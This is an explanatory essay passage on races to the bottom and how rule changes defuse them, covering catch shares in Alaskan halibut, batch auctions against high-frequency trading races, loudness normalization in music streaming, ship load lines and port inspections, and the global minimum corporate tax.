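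Even if the estimate of the benefits was ten times too high, acting alone would still have been worthwhile for the United States, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. In the ten-country example, it would be a country whose own share of the benefit is larger than its cost, and it would phase out CFCs whatever the others did. A few such countries can bring a treaty much closer to its tipping point. They can also afford to pay others to join, which Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) considers an important difference from climate change. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the problem was easy to explain, since people understood the risk of skin cancer, and that scientists largely agreed on the cause.

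Much of this applies to matches too. By 1906, France, Switzerland and Denmark had already banned white phosphorus on their own. By then there was also a substitute that customers liked, so people could keep using matches, just as they could keep using refrigerators.

CFCs had no ready substitute in 1987. DuPont and its competitors had put little money into finding one while they expected CFCs to stay legal, and the treaty created a market for one. The low cost of switching was partly a result of the treaty. Match makers already had a substitute, but Diamond left it mostly unused for a decade, until a tax made its competitors switch too. A good substitute made both rules much easier to pass, but the American match industry, at least, still needed the rule.

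Sunstein's argument also explains American policy better than other countries' policies. Britain was much more reluctant than the United States to limit CFCs (Orszag and Dinan, 2011, *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*), and India wanted to make more of them. For countries like these, the trade ban and the fund probably mattered much more than skin cancer. Without the ban and the fund, CFC production could have moved to countries that stayed outside the treaty.

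The trade ban worked on a narrow group of products that customs officers could identify. Barrett doubts that governments could do the same for greenhouse gases, because making almost anything releases some, and nobody can tell from a shirt or a steel beam how much. A tariff based on those emissions would need records from the factory. A broad ban would reduce its members' own trade so much that outsiders might not believe the threat.

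## Changing how the contest is scored in fishing, share trading and recorded music

In some races the prize is limited. Fishing boats compete for a fixed catch, traders for a share at an out-of-date price, and record labels for a listener's attention. AI companies racing to be first may be in a similar contest. Each competitor can win more by spending more on speed or loudness, but when they all do, they divide the same prize at a higher cost. Reformers in fishing, share trading and music have tried to keep the competition while changing what it rewards.

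### Why the extra spending cancels out

Suppose ten boats compete for fish worth 100, and each boat's share of the catch equals its share of all the money spent on engines, gear and crew. A boat that spends $x_i$ earns

$$100 \times \frac{x_i}{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{10}} - x_i$$

If the other nine boats spend 9 each, the tenth does best by spending 9 too. Each boat then catches fish worth 10 and keeps 1, so together they spend 90 to catch fish worth 100. If all ten halved their spending, each would still catch 10 and would keep 5.5. But if one boat went back to spending 9, it would catch 18.2 and keep 9.2, so the lower spending would not last.

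A regulator could limit spending directly, for example by restricting the size of boats, but owners might then buy bigger engines. The alternative is to make spending matter less. If a boat's share of the catch depends on $x_i^r$ instead of $x_i$, spending settles at $9r$ per boat. When $r$ is 0.1, each boat spends 0.9 and keeps 9.1, and when $r$ is zero, no boat gains by spending more.

### The race for Alaska's halibut

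Before 1995, managers of the Alaskan halibut fishery set a limit on the total catch but did not divide it among the boats. A fish belonged to whoever landed it. As more boats joined, managers shortened the season to stay within the limit, and crews fished harder in the time that remained. By the early 1990s the season had shrunk to a few openings of about a day each, in which boats landed nearly 50 million pounds of halibut a year.

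A crew that stayed in port during a storm could miss much of its year's income. Crews also set more lines than they could retrieve before an opening ended, and the abandoned hooks went on killing fish. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota* (2016) reports that lost gear killed between 0.8 and 3.3 million pounds of halibut a year from 1985 to 1994, but less than 0.4 million in every year since. Because nearly all the halibut reached port at once, processors had to freeze most of it.

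In 1995 the council introduced catch shares, which give each holder a right to a fixed fraction of the total allowed catch. Someone with 0.1 per cent of a 50-million-pound limit can land 50,000 pounds at any time in a season of about eight months. A faster boat no longer brings its owner more fish, though an owner can still earn more by fishing cheaply or selling when prices are high. The council had debated how to limit access for fourteen years, according to *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program* (Pautzke and Oliver, 1997).

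The table uses the council's figures. The season index is the share of possible fishing days on which boats fished, and the last row is revenue divided by landings.

| Alaskan halibut | 1992–94 average | 1998 | 2007 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season index | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Active boats | 3,350 | 1,599 | 1,210 | 920 |
| Landings (million pounds) | 48.2 | 51.4 | 49.3 | 15.8 |
| Revenue (millions of 2010 dollars) | 87 | 89 | 223 | 90 |
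| Revenue per pound (2010 dollars) | 1.80 | 1.73 | 4.52 | 5.70 |

The race ended almost immediately. With a longer season, processors could sell more halibut fresh, and the fresh share of production rose from 20 per cent to an average of 48 per cent. That helped prices, but it cannot explain the whole increase, because fishermen earned no more per pound in 1998 than before the change. Once fishermen could choose when and where to sell, they also gained at the expense of processors, whose margins shrank.

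Landings fell after the mid-2000s because managers cut the limit as the stock declined. Halibut were growing more slowly and fewer young fish were joining the stock, but biologists have found no direct link between these changes and the catch shares. Ending a race does not guarantee plenty of fish, but it did make the limit easier to enforce. The fleet exceeded the limit on average in the last three years of the race and has stayed within it since.

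The effect on safety is less clear than the effect on the season. Early research found that the death rate in the halibut and sablefish fleet fell significantly in the six years after the change, and most captains and permit holders surveyed thought fishing had become safer. Government safety researchers later examined a longer period, from 1991 to 2015, for the council's review. They counted 32 deaths and found no clear trend in the death rate. There were no deaths for three years after catch shares began, but several later years were bad, including 2006, when four people died.

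That comparison includes only four years before the change, so it could easily miss a real improvement. The Coast Guard also introduced new safety rules at about the same time, which makes it hard to credit catch shares with the early decline. Severe weather contributed to all four of the fatal sinkings and capsizings after 2000. Catch shares let captains wait for better weather but do not ensure that they do.

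### What happened in other fisheries

Halibut could have been an unusually favourable case. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (2017), Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith tested whether catch shares generally slow the race by studying 39 American fisheries that had adopted them. They matched each one with a similar fishery that had not, and compared how the two spread their catch through the year, both before and after the change. This kept them from mistaking a shift in weather or fuel prices that affected both fisheries for an effect of the policy.

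The researchers found strong evidence that catch shares lengthened seasons. Smith told Mongabay, in *Protecting fish and fishers economists say catch shares work* (2017), that this was the first "broad systematic evidence" of the effect. There were exceptions among fleets that catch several species, where fishermen sometimes hurried to catch the less valuable fish so they could take more care over the rest. The study left out fisheries without monthly catch data, such as Alaskan crab, and measured the timing of catches, not the health of the stocks.

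Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, used catch records as a proxy for fish stocks. The records covered 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted tradable catch shares by the end of the period. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below a tenth of its highest recorded catch. By this measure, about 27 per cent of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003, and the rate among those with catch shares was roughly half the rate among the others.

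Governments might have introduced catch shares mainly in fisheries that were already doing well. To allow for this, the researchers matched fisheries by region, genus or species. This narrowed the estimated difference in the collapse rate from 13.7 percentage points to about 7, and each further year of catch shares lowered the collapse rate by about another half a point. That was enough to offset the worldwide trend, as the share of other fisheries that had collapsed was rising by about half a point a year. The researchers calculated that if every fishery had switched in 1970, only 9 per cent would have collapsed by 2003.

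The 9 per cent figure is based on the assumption that catch shares would work as well in places with weak governments as they did in Iceland, New Zealand, Australia and Alaska, where many of the early programmes were. A catch can also fall because managers cut the limit or buyers lose interest, even if there are plenty of fish. More importantly, catch-share fisheries divide up a limit that scientists have helped to set, while many of the others may have had no effective limit. Some of the benefit that Costello and colleagues found may therefore come from the limit rather than from dividing it. Their evidence that catch shares save fish is weaker than Birkenbach's evidence that they end a race.

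### Who received the shares

When the council created the halibut shares, it gave them free to people who had owned or leased a boat that landed halibut or sablefish between 1988 and 1990. The size of each share depended on the holder's best five years of landings from 1984 to 1990. Deckhands and processors received nothing for their years of work. The 1990 cut-off was meant to stop owners from gaining larger shares by fishing harder while the council was still debating.

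Many of the first shares were too small to be worth fishing, so their holders sold them. The number of holders fell from 4,829 to 2,772 by 2010, according to *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish*. With fewer boats at sea, the halibut and sablefish fleets probably lost several thousand crew jobs. The remaining jobs seem to be steadier and better paid.

By 2015 newcomers held 56 per cent of the halibut shares. They mostly had to buy shares that the first generation had received for free, and prices had risen. Some early recipients stayed ashore and hired skippers. Hired skippers landed 13 per cent of the catch-share halibut from ordinary fishing boats in 1995 and 40 per cent in 2014. The Native Village of Eyak, an Alaskan tribe with a long history of halibut fishing, asked about its quota in December 1994 and learned that applications had closed that July.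 It has since lost two lawsuits and asked the council for a share.

The council tried to slow consolidation by capping how much one person could hold and one boat could land, and it restricted trade between boats of different sizes. Economists have estimated that the trading restrictions reduced the value of the halibut fishery by about $117 million over the life of the programme. The restrictions protected some small boats, but they also kept more boats at sea than were needed.

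None of these objections means the race was better. A government could auction the shares, or give some to crews and coastal villages, and boats would still have no reason to race. But the boat owners might have been less willing to agree. The council earned nothing from the race and had the legal power to end it, yet doing so took fourteen years, and the owners who might have fought the change received a valuable asset.

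Charter boats that take tourists fishing stayed outside the programme. In southeast Alaska they caught more than their guideline amount from 2007 to 2010, despite tighter limits on what each customer could keep. A catch share is worth less if people without one can take fish from the same stock.

### How a few microseconds make money

A stock exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell each share and processes new messages one at a time in the order they arrive. Some offers come from market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell and earn the small gap between the two prices. This gap, called the spread, is part of what investors pay to trade.

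Suppose a market maker offers 100 shares at £100.01 when they are worth £100.00, and news then raises their value to £100.10. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while several fast traders try to accept it. If a trader gets in first, even by a microsecond (a millionth of a second), it buys the shares at the old price and gains 9 pence on each, so it makes £9 and the market maker loses £9. Everyone saw the same news, so the trader won because its connection was faster, not because it knew more about the company.

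The market maker has to beat every other trader to avoid the loss, so even a very fast one often fails. It recovers its losses by widening the spread, so pension funds and other investors pay slightly more for every trade. Fast traders have to keep buying better equipment to keep up with one another. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, gives the example of a privately built $300 million cable from 2010 that shortened the route between Chicago and New York. It saved about three milliseconds on a round trip, but microwave links were soon faster.

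In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) examined what this spending achieved by comparing the prices of a Chicago futures contract and a New York fund that both follow the same index of American shares. Over minutes the two prices moved almost together, but over a few milliseconds they did not, so a fast trader could buy one and sell the other at a profit. As traders became much faster between 2005 and 2011, the typical opportunity went from lasting 97 milliseconds to lasting 7, but the profit on each one stayed about the same, so traders could still make money by being fastest.

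### Counting the races in London

Ordinary market data show who bought a share but not who tried and failed, so a race looks like a normal purchase. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) obtained the messages that traders had sent to the London Stock Exchange, including requests that failed. These messages showed both the winner and the losers when several firms tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same moment.

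They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, and they made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and of the losses, so mostly the same companies were repeatedly beating one another.

The average race was worth only half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can move. But together the races cost investors about 0.5 basis points, or £5 on every £100,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending them would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 per cent. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide.

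The worldwide figure is the least certain, because it applies results from one exchange to markets with other rules and trading firms. The London measurements are much stronger, because the messages recorded the losing attempts directly. But the study measured only the races, so it does not show that high-frequency trading as a whole harms investors. Defenders of high-frequency trading say that it makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in. An investor can gain from computerised market makers and still pay more than necessary because other firms race to trade at the market makers' outdated prices.

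### A frequent batch auction

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together in an auction. Everyone who trades in the auction gets the same price, set so that the number of shares people want to buy matches the number on offer. An order that arrives at the start of the interval has no advantage over one that arrives near the end.

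In the earlier example, suppose the news comes 40 milliseconds into a 100-millisecond auction. The market maker then has 60 milliseconds to cancel the old offer, which is plenty for a computer, so the fast traders find nothing to buy at £100.01.

Now suppose the news comes so late that the market maker cannot cancel in time, but three fast traders can still send orders. Each wants 100 shares, and only 100 are for sale. One bids £100.08, another £100.09 and the third £100.10. The exchange sets a price above £100.09 and no higher than £100.10, so that only one of them still wants to buy. The market maker loses less than a penny a share instead of 9 pence, because competition among the traders has driven the price close to the new value.

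| When the news arrives | Continuous trading | Batch auction every 100 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Early enough for the market maker to cancel | Fastest message wins, and the market maker may lose £9 | Market maker cancels and loses nothing |
| Too late to cancel, but several traders can bid | Fastest message wins, and the market maker may lose £9 | Traders bid against one another, and the market maker loses less than £1 |
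| Only one trader can react before the auction closes | That trader gains £9 | That trader gains £9 |

When auctions are held every 100 milliseconds (100,000 microseconds), a trader who is 10 microseconds faster than everyone else gains only if news arrives in the last 10 microseconds before an auction closes. This happens for one piece of news in 10,000, whereas in continuous trading the same lead wins every time. An advantage worth £9 per race in continuous trading is therefore worth less than a tenth of a penny on average in the auctions, too little to pay for a new cable.

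Traders would still compete, but on price. Budish and colleagues also told the American futures regulator that market makers would offer more shares at each price, which would make sudden crashes less likely. Investors would have to wait up to a tenth of a second, which would hardly matter to most of them.

### Why exchanges have kept continuous trading

Few exchanges have adopted the idea. Cboe runs short auctions in Europe alongside its continuous market. Taiwan's stock exchange used to hold auctions every few seconds but switched to continuous trading in 2020.

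Exchanges write their own trading rules, subject to a regulator's approval, and they make money from the race by selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. In a talk summarised in a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, Budish argues that modern exchanges earn their money from data and speed, not from trading fees, and that this affects their willingness to change the market's design. An exchange that ended the race would make its fastest services much less valuable.

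An exchange that switched to auctions might hope to win business from its rivals by offering investors lower costs. But if the auctions proved popular, the rivals could copy them, and the first exchange would lose its lead as well as its income from speed. Its auctions also wouldn't stop the races on other exchanges that trade the same shares. A regulator could require all the exchanges to switch together, but the design has had little testing at that scale.

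Some exchanges have tried a smaller change, known as a speed bump. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre that delays them by 350 microseconds. A delay that applies equally to every message does not change who arrives first, so by itself it does not end the race between a fast trader and a market maker trying to cancel its quote. IEX's delay helps because the exchange watches prices elsewhere and can adjust certain orders automatically while the fast traders' messages are still in the coil.

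Another kind of speed bump delays only traders who want to accept an existing offer, which gives market makers time to cancel it. In 2020 the American securities regulator rejected such a plan from one of Cboe's exchanges because the exchange had not shown that the delay would treat traders fairly. Market makers might also use the extra time to withdraw offers from ordinary investors. A batch auction avoids that problem because everyone has the same deadline.

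### How records became louder

When two recordings play at the same volume setting, the louder one stands out, and listeners often think it sounds better. A record label therefore had a reason to make its song slightly louder than the one before it on the radio. Once other labels did the same, in what engineers call the loudness war, no song stood out and listeners turned the volume down.

A digital recording has a maximum level, which engineers call 0 dBFS (decibels relative to full scale). A song whose loudest drumbeat already reaches that level can become louder only if the engineer raises the rest of it. A compressor does this by turning down the peaks and then turning up the whole recording, as SoundGuys explains in *The loudness war*. The peaks return to their original level, but the average level is higher. With too much compression, drums lose their punch and the music sounds flat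 or distorted.

Engineers once left more room between a recording's average level and its peaks. *8 Bits to End the Loudness War* (2026) measured a 1991 master of Nirvana's "Something in the Way" whose average level was 17.8 decibels below its highest peak. In the choruses of the 2021 remaster, the waveform is flattened at a limit just below the digital ceiling.

Recordings became louder over the longer term. Sound on Sound's *'Dynamic Range' & The Loudness War* compared popular music from 1969 to 2010, with every recording set to the same peak, and found that the average level had risen closer to the short peaks. The difference in loudness between quiet and loud passages did not clearly shrink. Heavy compression was also part of the sound of some styles, so not every loud record was an attempt to outdo a competitor.

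### Turning loud records down

Loudness normalization removes the advantage by adjusting the volume during playback. The service measures how loud each recording is and turns it up or down to a common target. The usual measure comes from ITU-R BS.1770, a standard from the United Nations' telecommunications agency. It filters the sound to reflect how people hear different pitches, then calculates

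$$L = -0.691 + 10\log_{10}\sum_i G_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the average power of the filtered sound in channel $i$, and $G_i$ is that channel's weight. The result is in LUFS (loudness units relative to full scale), where a difference of one unit is one decibel. The current method leaves out silence and very quiet passages, so a producer cannot lower the measured loudness of an advertisement by adding a few silent seconds.

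European broadcasters adopted a target of −23 LUFS in a recommendation called EBU R128. Many music streaming services use −14 LUFS. The table shows what a service with a −14 LUFS target does to two versions of the same song.

| | Less compressed version | Heavily compressed version |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness before playback | −14 LUFS | −8 LUFS |
| Highest peak before playback | −1 dBFS | −1 dBFS |
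| Change made by the service | none | 6 decibels quieter |
| Loudness the listener hears | −14 LUFS | −14 LUFS |
| Highest peak the listener hears | −1 dBFS | −7 dBFS |

Both versions now sound about equally loud, but the compressed one has weaker peaks, so the label has lost some of the music's punch without gaining any volume. The label can still compress a song if it likes the sound, and nobody has to inspect studios or impose fines.

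Streaming services had good reason to make the change, because listeners dislike having to adjust the volume between songs and the services earned nothing from louder masters. A group of engineers led by Bob Katz published a *Recommendation for Loudness of Audio Streaming and Network File Playback* (2015) for the Audio Engineering Society. Eelco Grimm, a researcher in Utrecht, then analysed 4.2 million albums with the streaming service Tidal and found evidence of the loudness war in them. He recommended setting one volume for a whole album, so that its quiet songs stay quieter than its loud ones, with a target of −14 LUFS on mobile devices. Tidal adopted the recommendation and reported good results.

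Services also chose their loudness targets partly with competitors in mind, because a service that played everything much more quietly than its rivals might have seemed worse to someone who tried both. A common standard removes that worry, and most of the large services have settled on similar targets. Production Advice, a site run by the mastering engineer Ian Shepherd, reports that all the major platforms now normalize loudness by default.

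### Whether the music became less compressed

Labels have not simply adopted the services' targets, and most recordings still seem to be louder than them. *Exploring trends in audio mixes and masters* (2024) found that about 79 per cent of the finished masters in its dataset were above Spotify's recommended −14 LUFS, and nearly 92 per cent were above Apple Music's −16. Many were close to −14, so the excess was often small. The study did not compare the same kinds of music before and after normalization, so it cannot show whether compression would have been worse without it.

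Loud masters still have an advantage in some places. Pro Tools Expert's *Why the loudness war still isn't over* notes that some listeners switch normalization off and that most players in web browsers did not use it. It also cites a new Beatles single that measured −6 LUFS, which a service with a −14 target would turn down by 8 decibels. *8 Bits to End the Loudness War* likewise finds that players often bypass normalization or apply it inconsistently. A label that sends the same master everywhere may choose a loud one because some players won't turn it down.

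Habit probably also keeps masters loud. A musician may compare a new master with an older hit without matching their volumes, and ask the engineer to make the new one louder. On a normalized service, this is like the race in which managers wrongly believe that a lower standard brings them business, because the extra loudness no longer gives a competitive advantage but still reduces sound quality. A loud master's only disadvantage under normalization is its loss of dynamics, so someone who likes the compressed sound has no reason to change.

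Normalization has therefore weakened the incentive to make louder recordings much more clearly than it has changed the recordings themselves. A few streaming companies were able to introduce it as a default setting without asking the record labels to agree. Stock exchanges have similar control over their trading rules, but they would lose income if they used it to weaken their own race.

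## Governments that compete by lowering standards in shipping and tax

When a company can choose whose rules apply to it, governments compete for its business, as stock exchanges do. A shipowner in Athens can register a tanker in Liberia and carry oil for the same customers as before. A software group can book its profits in a country where it employs hardly anyone. The chosen country collects a fee or some tax, while most of the harm, in oil spills or lost revenue, falls elsewhere. Brandeis described American states competing in the same way for company charters.

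### The Plimsoll line

Extra cargo earns a shipowner more per voyage, but the ship sits lower in the water and is more likely to sink in a storm. Owners in Victorian Britain could insure their ships, but crews risked their lives and could be jailed for refusing to sail. Around 1855 a prison inspector reported that nine out of 12 prisoners in south-west England were sailors who had refused to board ships they thought unseaworthy, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Samuel Plimsoll and ship safety*.

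Samuel Plimsoll, a coal merchant and member of Parliament, campaigned for a line on the hull to show how deeply a ship could safely be loaded. When the prime minister dropped a ship-safety bill in 1875, Plimsoll called other members "villains" and shook a fist in the Speaker's face. Many people blamed the shipowners' influence for the decision. Under public pressure, the government passed an act in 1876 that made load lines compulsory, but owners could choose where to paint them. Parliament did not fix the line's position until 1894.

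British shipowners complained that their foreign competitors escaped these rules even in British ports. David Lloyd George, the minister for trade, agreed in a speech recorded in Hansard (1906). Some foreign ships were arriving as much as 19 inches too deep in the water. When British inspectors condemned a ship as unseaworthy, its owner often sold it cheaply to a foreign company, which could then use it to undercut British ships.

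Inspectors could already detain a foreign ship that overloaded in a British port, but without a line on the hull they found overloading hard to prove. If they detained a ship and a survey then cleared it, the government had to pay damages, so they rarely took the risk. The *Merchant Shipping Act 1906* extended the load line, from 1909, to foreign ships arriving at or leaving British ports. It let the government exempt ships of countries whose own rules were equally effective. Britain was such an important trading country that many foreign owners could not afford to avoid its ports. An international convention on load lines followed in 1930.

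Britain also changed its tables in 1906 so that its own ships could load more deeply. In a 1913 article, *The Death Ships* (Papers Past), Edward Noble blamed foreign competition and said the change had cost lives. He counted 200 more deaths in foundered and missing ships in 1908–11 than in 1902–5, but admitted that the weather makes such comparisons unreliable. An official committee reported in 1915 that the claims of extra danger were unfounded, according to a minister speaking in Parliament in 1928 (Hansard). If the committee was right, competition loosened the rule without making ships less safe.

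Deaths in the British merchant fleet fell from 3,533 in 1872 to 1,113 in 1904. Lloyd George gave the safety rules some of the credit but thought much of the improvement came from steamships replacing sailing ships.

### Flags of convenience

Each ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is responsible for enforcing international rules on board. Owners use a flag of convenience when they register a ship in a country they have little connection with, usually for lighter rules or lower taxes. Panama opened its register to foreign owners in 1919. Liberia followed in 1948, with a registry organised by a former American secretary of state's company. *Second Registers* (Carlisle, 2009) recounts that many newly independent countries later did the same because registration fees were an easy source of income.

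Owners gained mainly from cheaper labour, since these registries let them hire crews from anywhere in the world. According to a 1954 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, American unions preferred to blame tax, repairs and regulation for the move to foreign flags, but conceded to a Senate committee that wages made up perhaps 90 per cent of the cost disadvantage of an American ship.

Ships under flags of convenience accounted for 5 per cent of world tonnage in 1950, 25 per cent in 1980 and 72 per cent in 2021, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Largest Countries of Ship Registry, 2020*. At the start of 2026, ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands made up about 45 per cent of the world's carrying capacity, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency.

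The traditional shipping countries responded much as New York had to New Jersey. Between 1984 and 1998, eleven of them set up second registers, which kept a ship under the national flag or that of a dependency but let its owner hire cheaper foreign crews and pay less tax. Carlisle finds that some of these registers kept a national fleet from leaving, while others achieved little. Governments created them specifically to stop ships from leaving, so they are good evidence of a race among governments over crewing rules and tax.

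The evidence on safety is more mixed. Many of the new registries had no inspectors of their own, and several tankers registered in Liberia caused notorious oil spills, including the Torrey Canyon off Britain in 1967 and the Amoco Cadiz off France in 1978. The Isle of Man's register required ships to be well maintained and was the cheapest for large tankers in the mid-1990s, yet it attracted far less tonnage than Panama or Liberia. Carlisle infers that many owners would pay more for lighter regulation. But Panama and Liberia had started several decades earlier, so habit may explain part of the difference.

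### Inspections in port

Britain and France could inspect Liberian ships that entered their ports, even though they could not make Liberia inspect them. A country's inspection of foreign ships in its ports is called port state control. In 1982 fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which now has 27 members (Paris MoU, 2026).

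The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2* (2025) sets out Britain's version of the rules. Officials rate every visiting ship as high, standard or low risk. The rating depends on the ship's age, type and flag, the records of its operator and of the organisation that certified it, and any faults or detentions in the previous 36 months. Inspectors examine a high-risk ship six months after its last inspection in the region, a standard-risk ship after 12 months and a low-risk one after 36.

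An inspector who finds a clear hazard can detain the ship until the owner fixes it, and the owner pays for the inspection. A ship that is detained repeatedly is banned from every port in the region, for at least three months the first time and at least 12 the second. A third ban lasts at least 24 months and ends only if the ship moves to a flag with a good record and meets other conditions. If the ship is detained again after that, the ban is permanent. A new owner or flag does not cancel a ban, so owners can no longer escape by selling the ship, as they could in 1906.

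The members also rank flags on white, grey and black lists, based on three years of inspections and detentions. A flag's position affects the risk rating of each ship that flies it. An owner who chooses a lax registry therefore risks more inspections and delays, which may cost more than the registry saves. Registries also have a reason to reject bad ships, because those ships make the flag less attractive to other owners.

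The largest open registries now do well on such measures. The Bahamas, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands and Panama each had no more than one poor mark out of 19 in an industry table described in MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). The International Chamber of Shipping, which compiles the table, represents shipowners, but it uses inspection results and treaty ratifications that others can check.

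Inspectors in the Paris MoU region made 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained 688 ships, according to Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non compliance*. The detention rate was 4.18 per cent, up from 3.81 per cent in 2023 but less than half the 2000 rate of over 9 per cent. In 2011 the members began inspecting low-risk ships less often, which should have raised the detention rate by increasing the share of bad ships among those inspected. The long-term fall therefore probably reflects a real improvement in the ships that visit Europe.

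Ship losses have fallen too. The world's fleet lost about 200 large ships a year in the early 1990s and 26 in 2023, according to Allianz Commercial's *Shipping losses hit all-time low despite increasing risks for the whole sector* (2024). The insurer's *Safety and Shipping Review 2026* (2026), which gives higher totals, reports an average of 111 losses a year in 2016–20 and 70 in 2021–25. Allianz credits regulation, better ship design and improved risk management, but nobody can say how much of the fall is due to port inspections. Some conditions for crews remain poor, and shipowners abandoned a record number of seafarers in 2025, more than 6,000.

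### Tankers that stay away from the inspectors

A ban from European ports has little effect on a tanker that carries Iranian or Russian oil to Asia. To evade Western sanctions, traders have assembled a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with obscure owners. Some of these ships use lax registries and change flags often. Others fly a false flag, which means they claim a registration that does not exist or that a fraudulent registry sold them without any government's authority.

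The database of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, listed 470 falsely flagged ships at the end of 2025 and 580 by mid-2026, according to 20Cube's *False flag vessel operations reach record levels in 2026* (2026). Windward, a maritime data company, identified 22 fraudulent registries. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026) reports Windward's estimate that about 430 tankers were active in the Iranian trade and that 62 per cent of them flew false flags.

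A ship sailing under a false flag has no genuine registration, so it is stateless and foreign navies have more freedom to board it. In early 2026 gCaptain (2026) reported that Western forces had stopped nine stateless tankers in just over eight weeks. Nearly 70 tankers had switched to Russia's flag since May 2025, 40 of them after the boardings began in December. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that some of the lax registries had also stopped accepting these ships.

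Russia used to benefit from keeping its distance from the old tankers that carried its oil, but it is now openly responsible for more of them. The ships are still sailing, though, and boarding one under a Russian flag could lead to a confrontation with Russia. The IMO is working on non-mandatory guidelines for registries, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025). Port state control has worked best on owners who need to trade with the countries that inspect their ships.

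### The fall in corporate tax rates

A multinational group can move profits without moving its factories or customers. For example, it can give its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay royalties to use them. The royalties reduce taxable profits where the group does business and increase them where the tax is low.

Suppose a small country taxes €100 million of local profits at 25 per cent and collects €25 million. If it cuts the rate to 5 per cent and foreign groups shift €1 billion of profits there from a large country, it collects €55 million. The large country, which also charges 25 per cent, loses €250 million. The small country gains €30 million, but the two governments together lose €220 million.

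The large country would be foolish to match the haven's rate. If it has €100 billion of profits to tax, cutting its rate to 5 per cent would cost it about €20 billion a year. It might still make a smaller cut to keep some companies from leaving. This helps explain why the lowest rates are mostly in small countries, while larger ones have reduced theirs without going nearly as low.

The average corporate tax rate across countries fell from about 40 per cent in 1980 to below 24 per cent by the early 2020s. The American federal rate fell from 46 per cent to 21. Britain's main rate fell from 52 per cent to 19 before the government raised it to 25 in 2023.

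Corporate tax revenue has held up much better than tax rates, because many governments removed deductions when they cut rates and because profits grew. Some governments also cut rates to encourage investment at home. The fall in rates therefore overstates how much revenue governments have lost to tax competition.

### How a 15 per cent minimum changes a haven's choice

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a global minimum tax of 15 per cent for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which ran the negotiations, calls the tax Pillar Two. A tax haven can keep a rate below 15 per cent, but another country can then collect the difference.

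Suppose a group from a participating country reports €100 million of profit in a haven that charges 5 per cent. The haven collects €5 million, and the group's home country collects the missing €10 million.

| | Haven collects | Home country collects | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum tax, haven charges 5% | €5m | €0 | €5m |
| Minimum tax, haven charges 5% | €5m | €10m | €15m |
| Minimum tax, haven charges 15% | €15m | €0 | €15m |

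The group pays €15 million whether the haven charges 5 per cent or 15, so the low rate no longer attracts it. If the haven stays at 5 per cent, another government collects the other €10 million. The haven can collect that money itself through a domestic top-up tax, which raises the rate to 15 per cent for large multinationals and leaves other companies' rates unchanged.

If neither the haven nor the home country collects the difference, a backup rule lets other countries where the group operates collect it. This reduces the leakage that weakens most agreements, because a group cannot escape the tax just by moving its headquarters to a country that has not joined. Countries also raise revenue by enforcing the rule, whereas members of the ozone treaty lost trade by enforcing its trade ban.

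Governments still have some room to compete. A group can exclude profit equal to a share of its payroll and physical assets in a country, eventually 5 per cent of each. If the group in the example had €100 million of each in the haven, it could exclude €10 million of profit, and the top-up would fall from €10 million to €9 million. This allowance favours countries where groups have factories and offices over those where they have only a registered address. Governments can also return some of the tax to companies through subsidies and certain tax credits.

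### The exemption for American groups

The United States objected to other countries taxing the low-taxed profits of its companies, which already faced American minimum taxes. On 5 January 2026 the OECD published a compromise that exempts groups with an American parent from both the home-country rule and the backup rule for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026 (EY, *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals*, 2026). These groups still have to pay domestic top-up taxes (A&O Shearman, *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax*, 2026).

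If the group in the example were American, no foreign government outside the haven could now collect the missing €10 million. The haven could still collect it through a domestic top-up tax, but it might worry that the group would move its profits to another haven that had no such tax. American minimum taxes limit what the group could save by moving, but they do not match the global system. The main American tax on foreign profits pools income from different countries, so high taxes in one can offset low taxes in another.

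The exemption therefore gives havens back some of their old incentive to compete for American profits. The arithmetic in the table still applies to groups from other participating countries. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consulting firm, expects domestic top-up taxes to become the main way of enforcing the minimum in most cases. No other country had qualified for the same exemption when the package came out. The compromise did not cancel American groups' obligations for 2024 and 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power* (2026).

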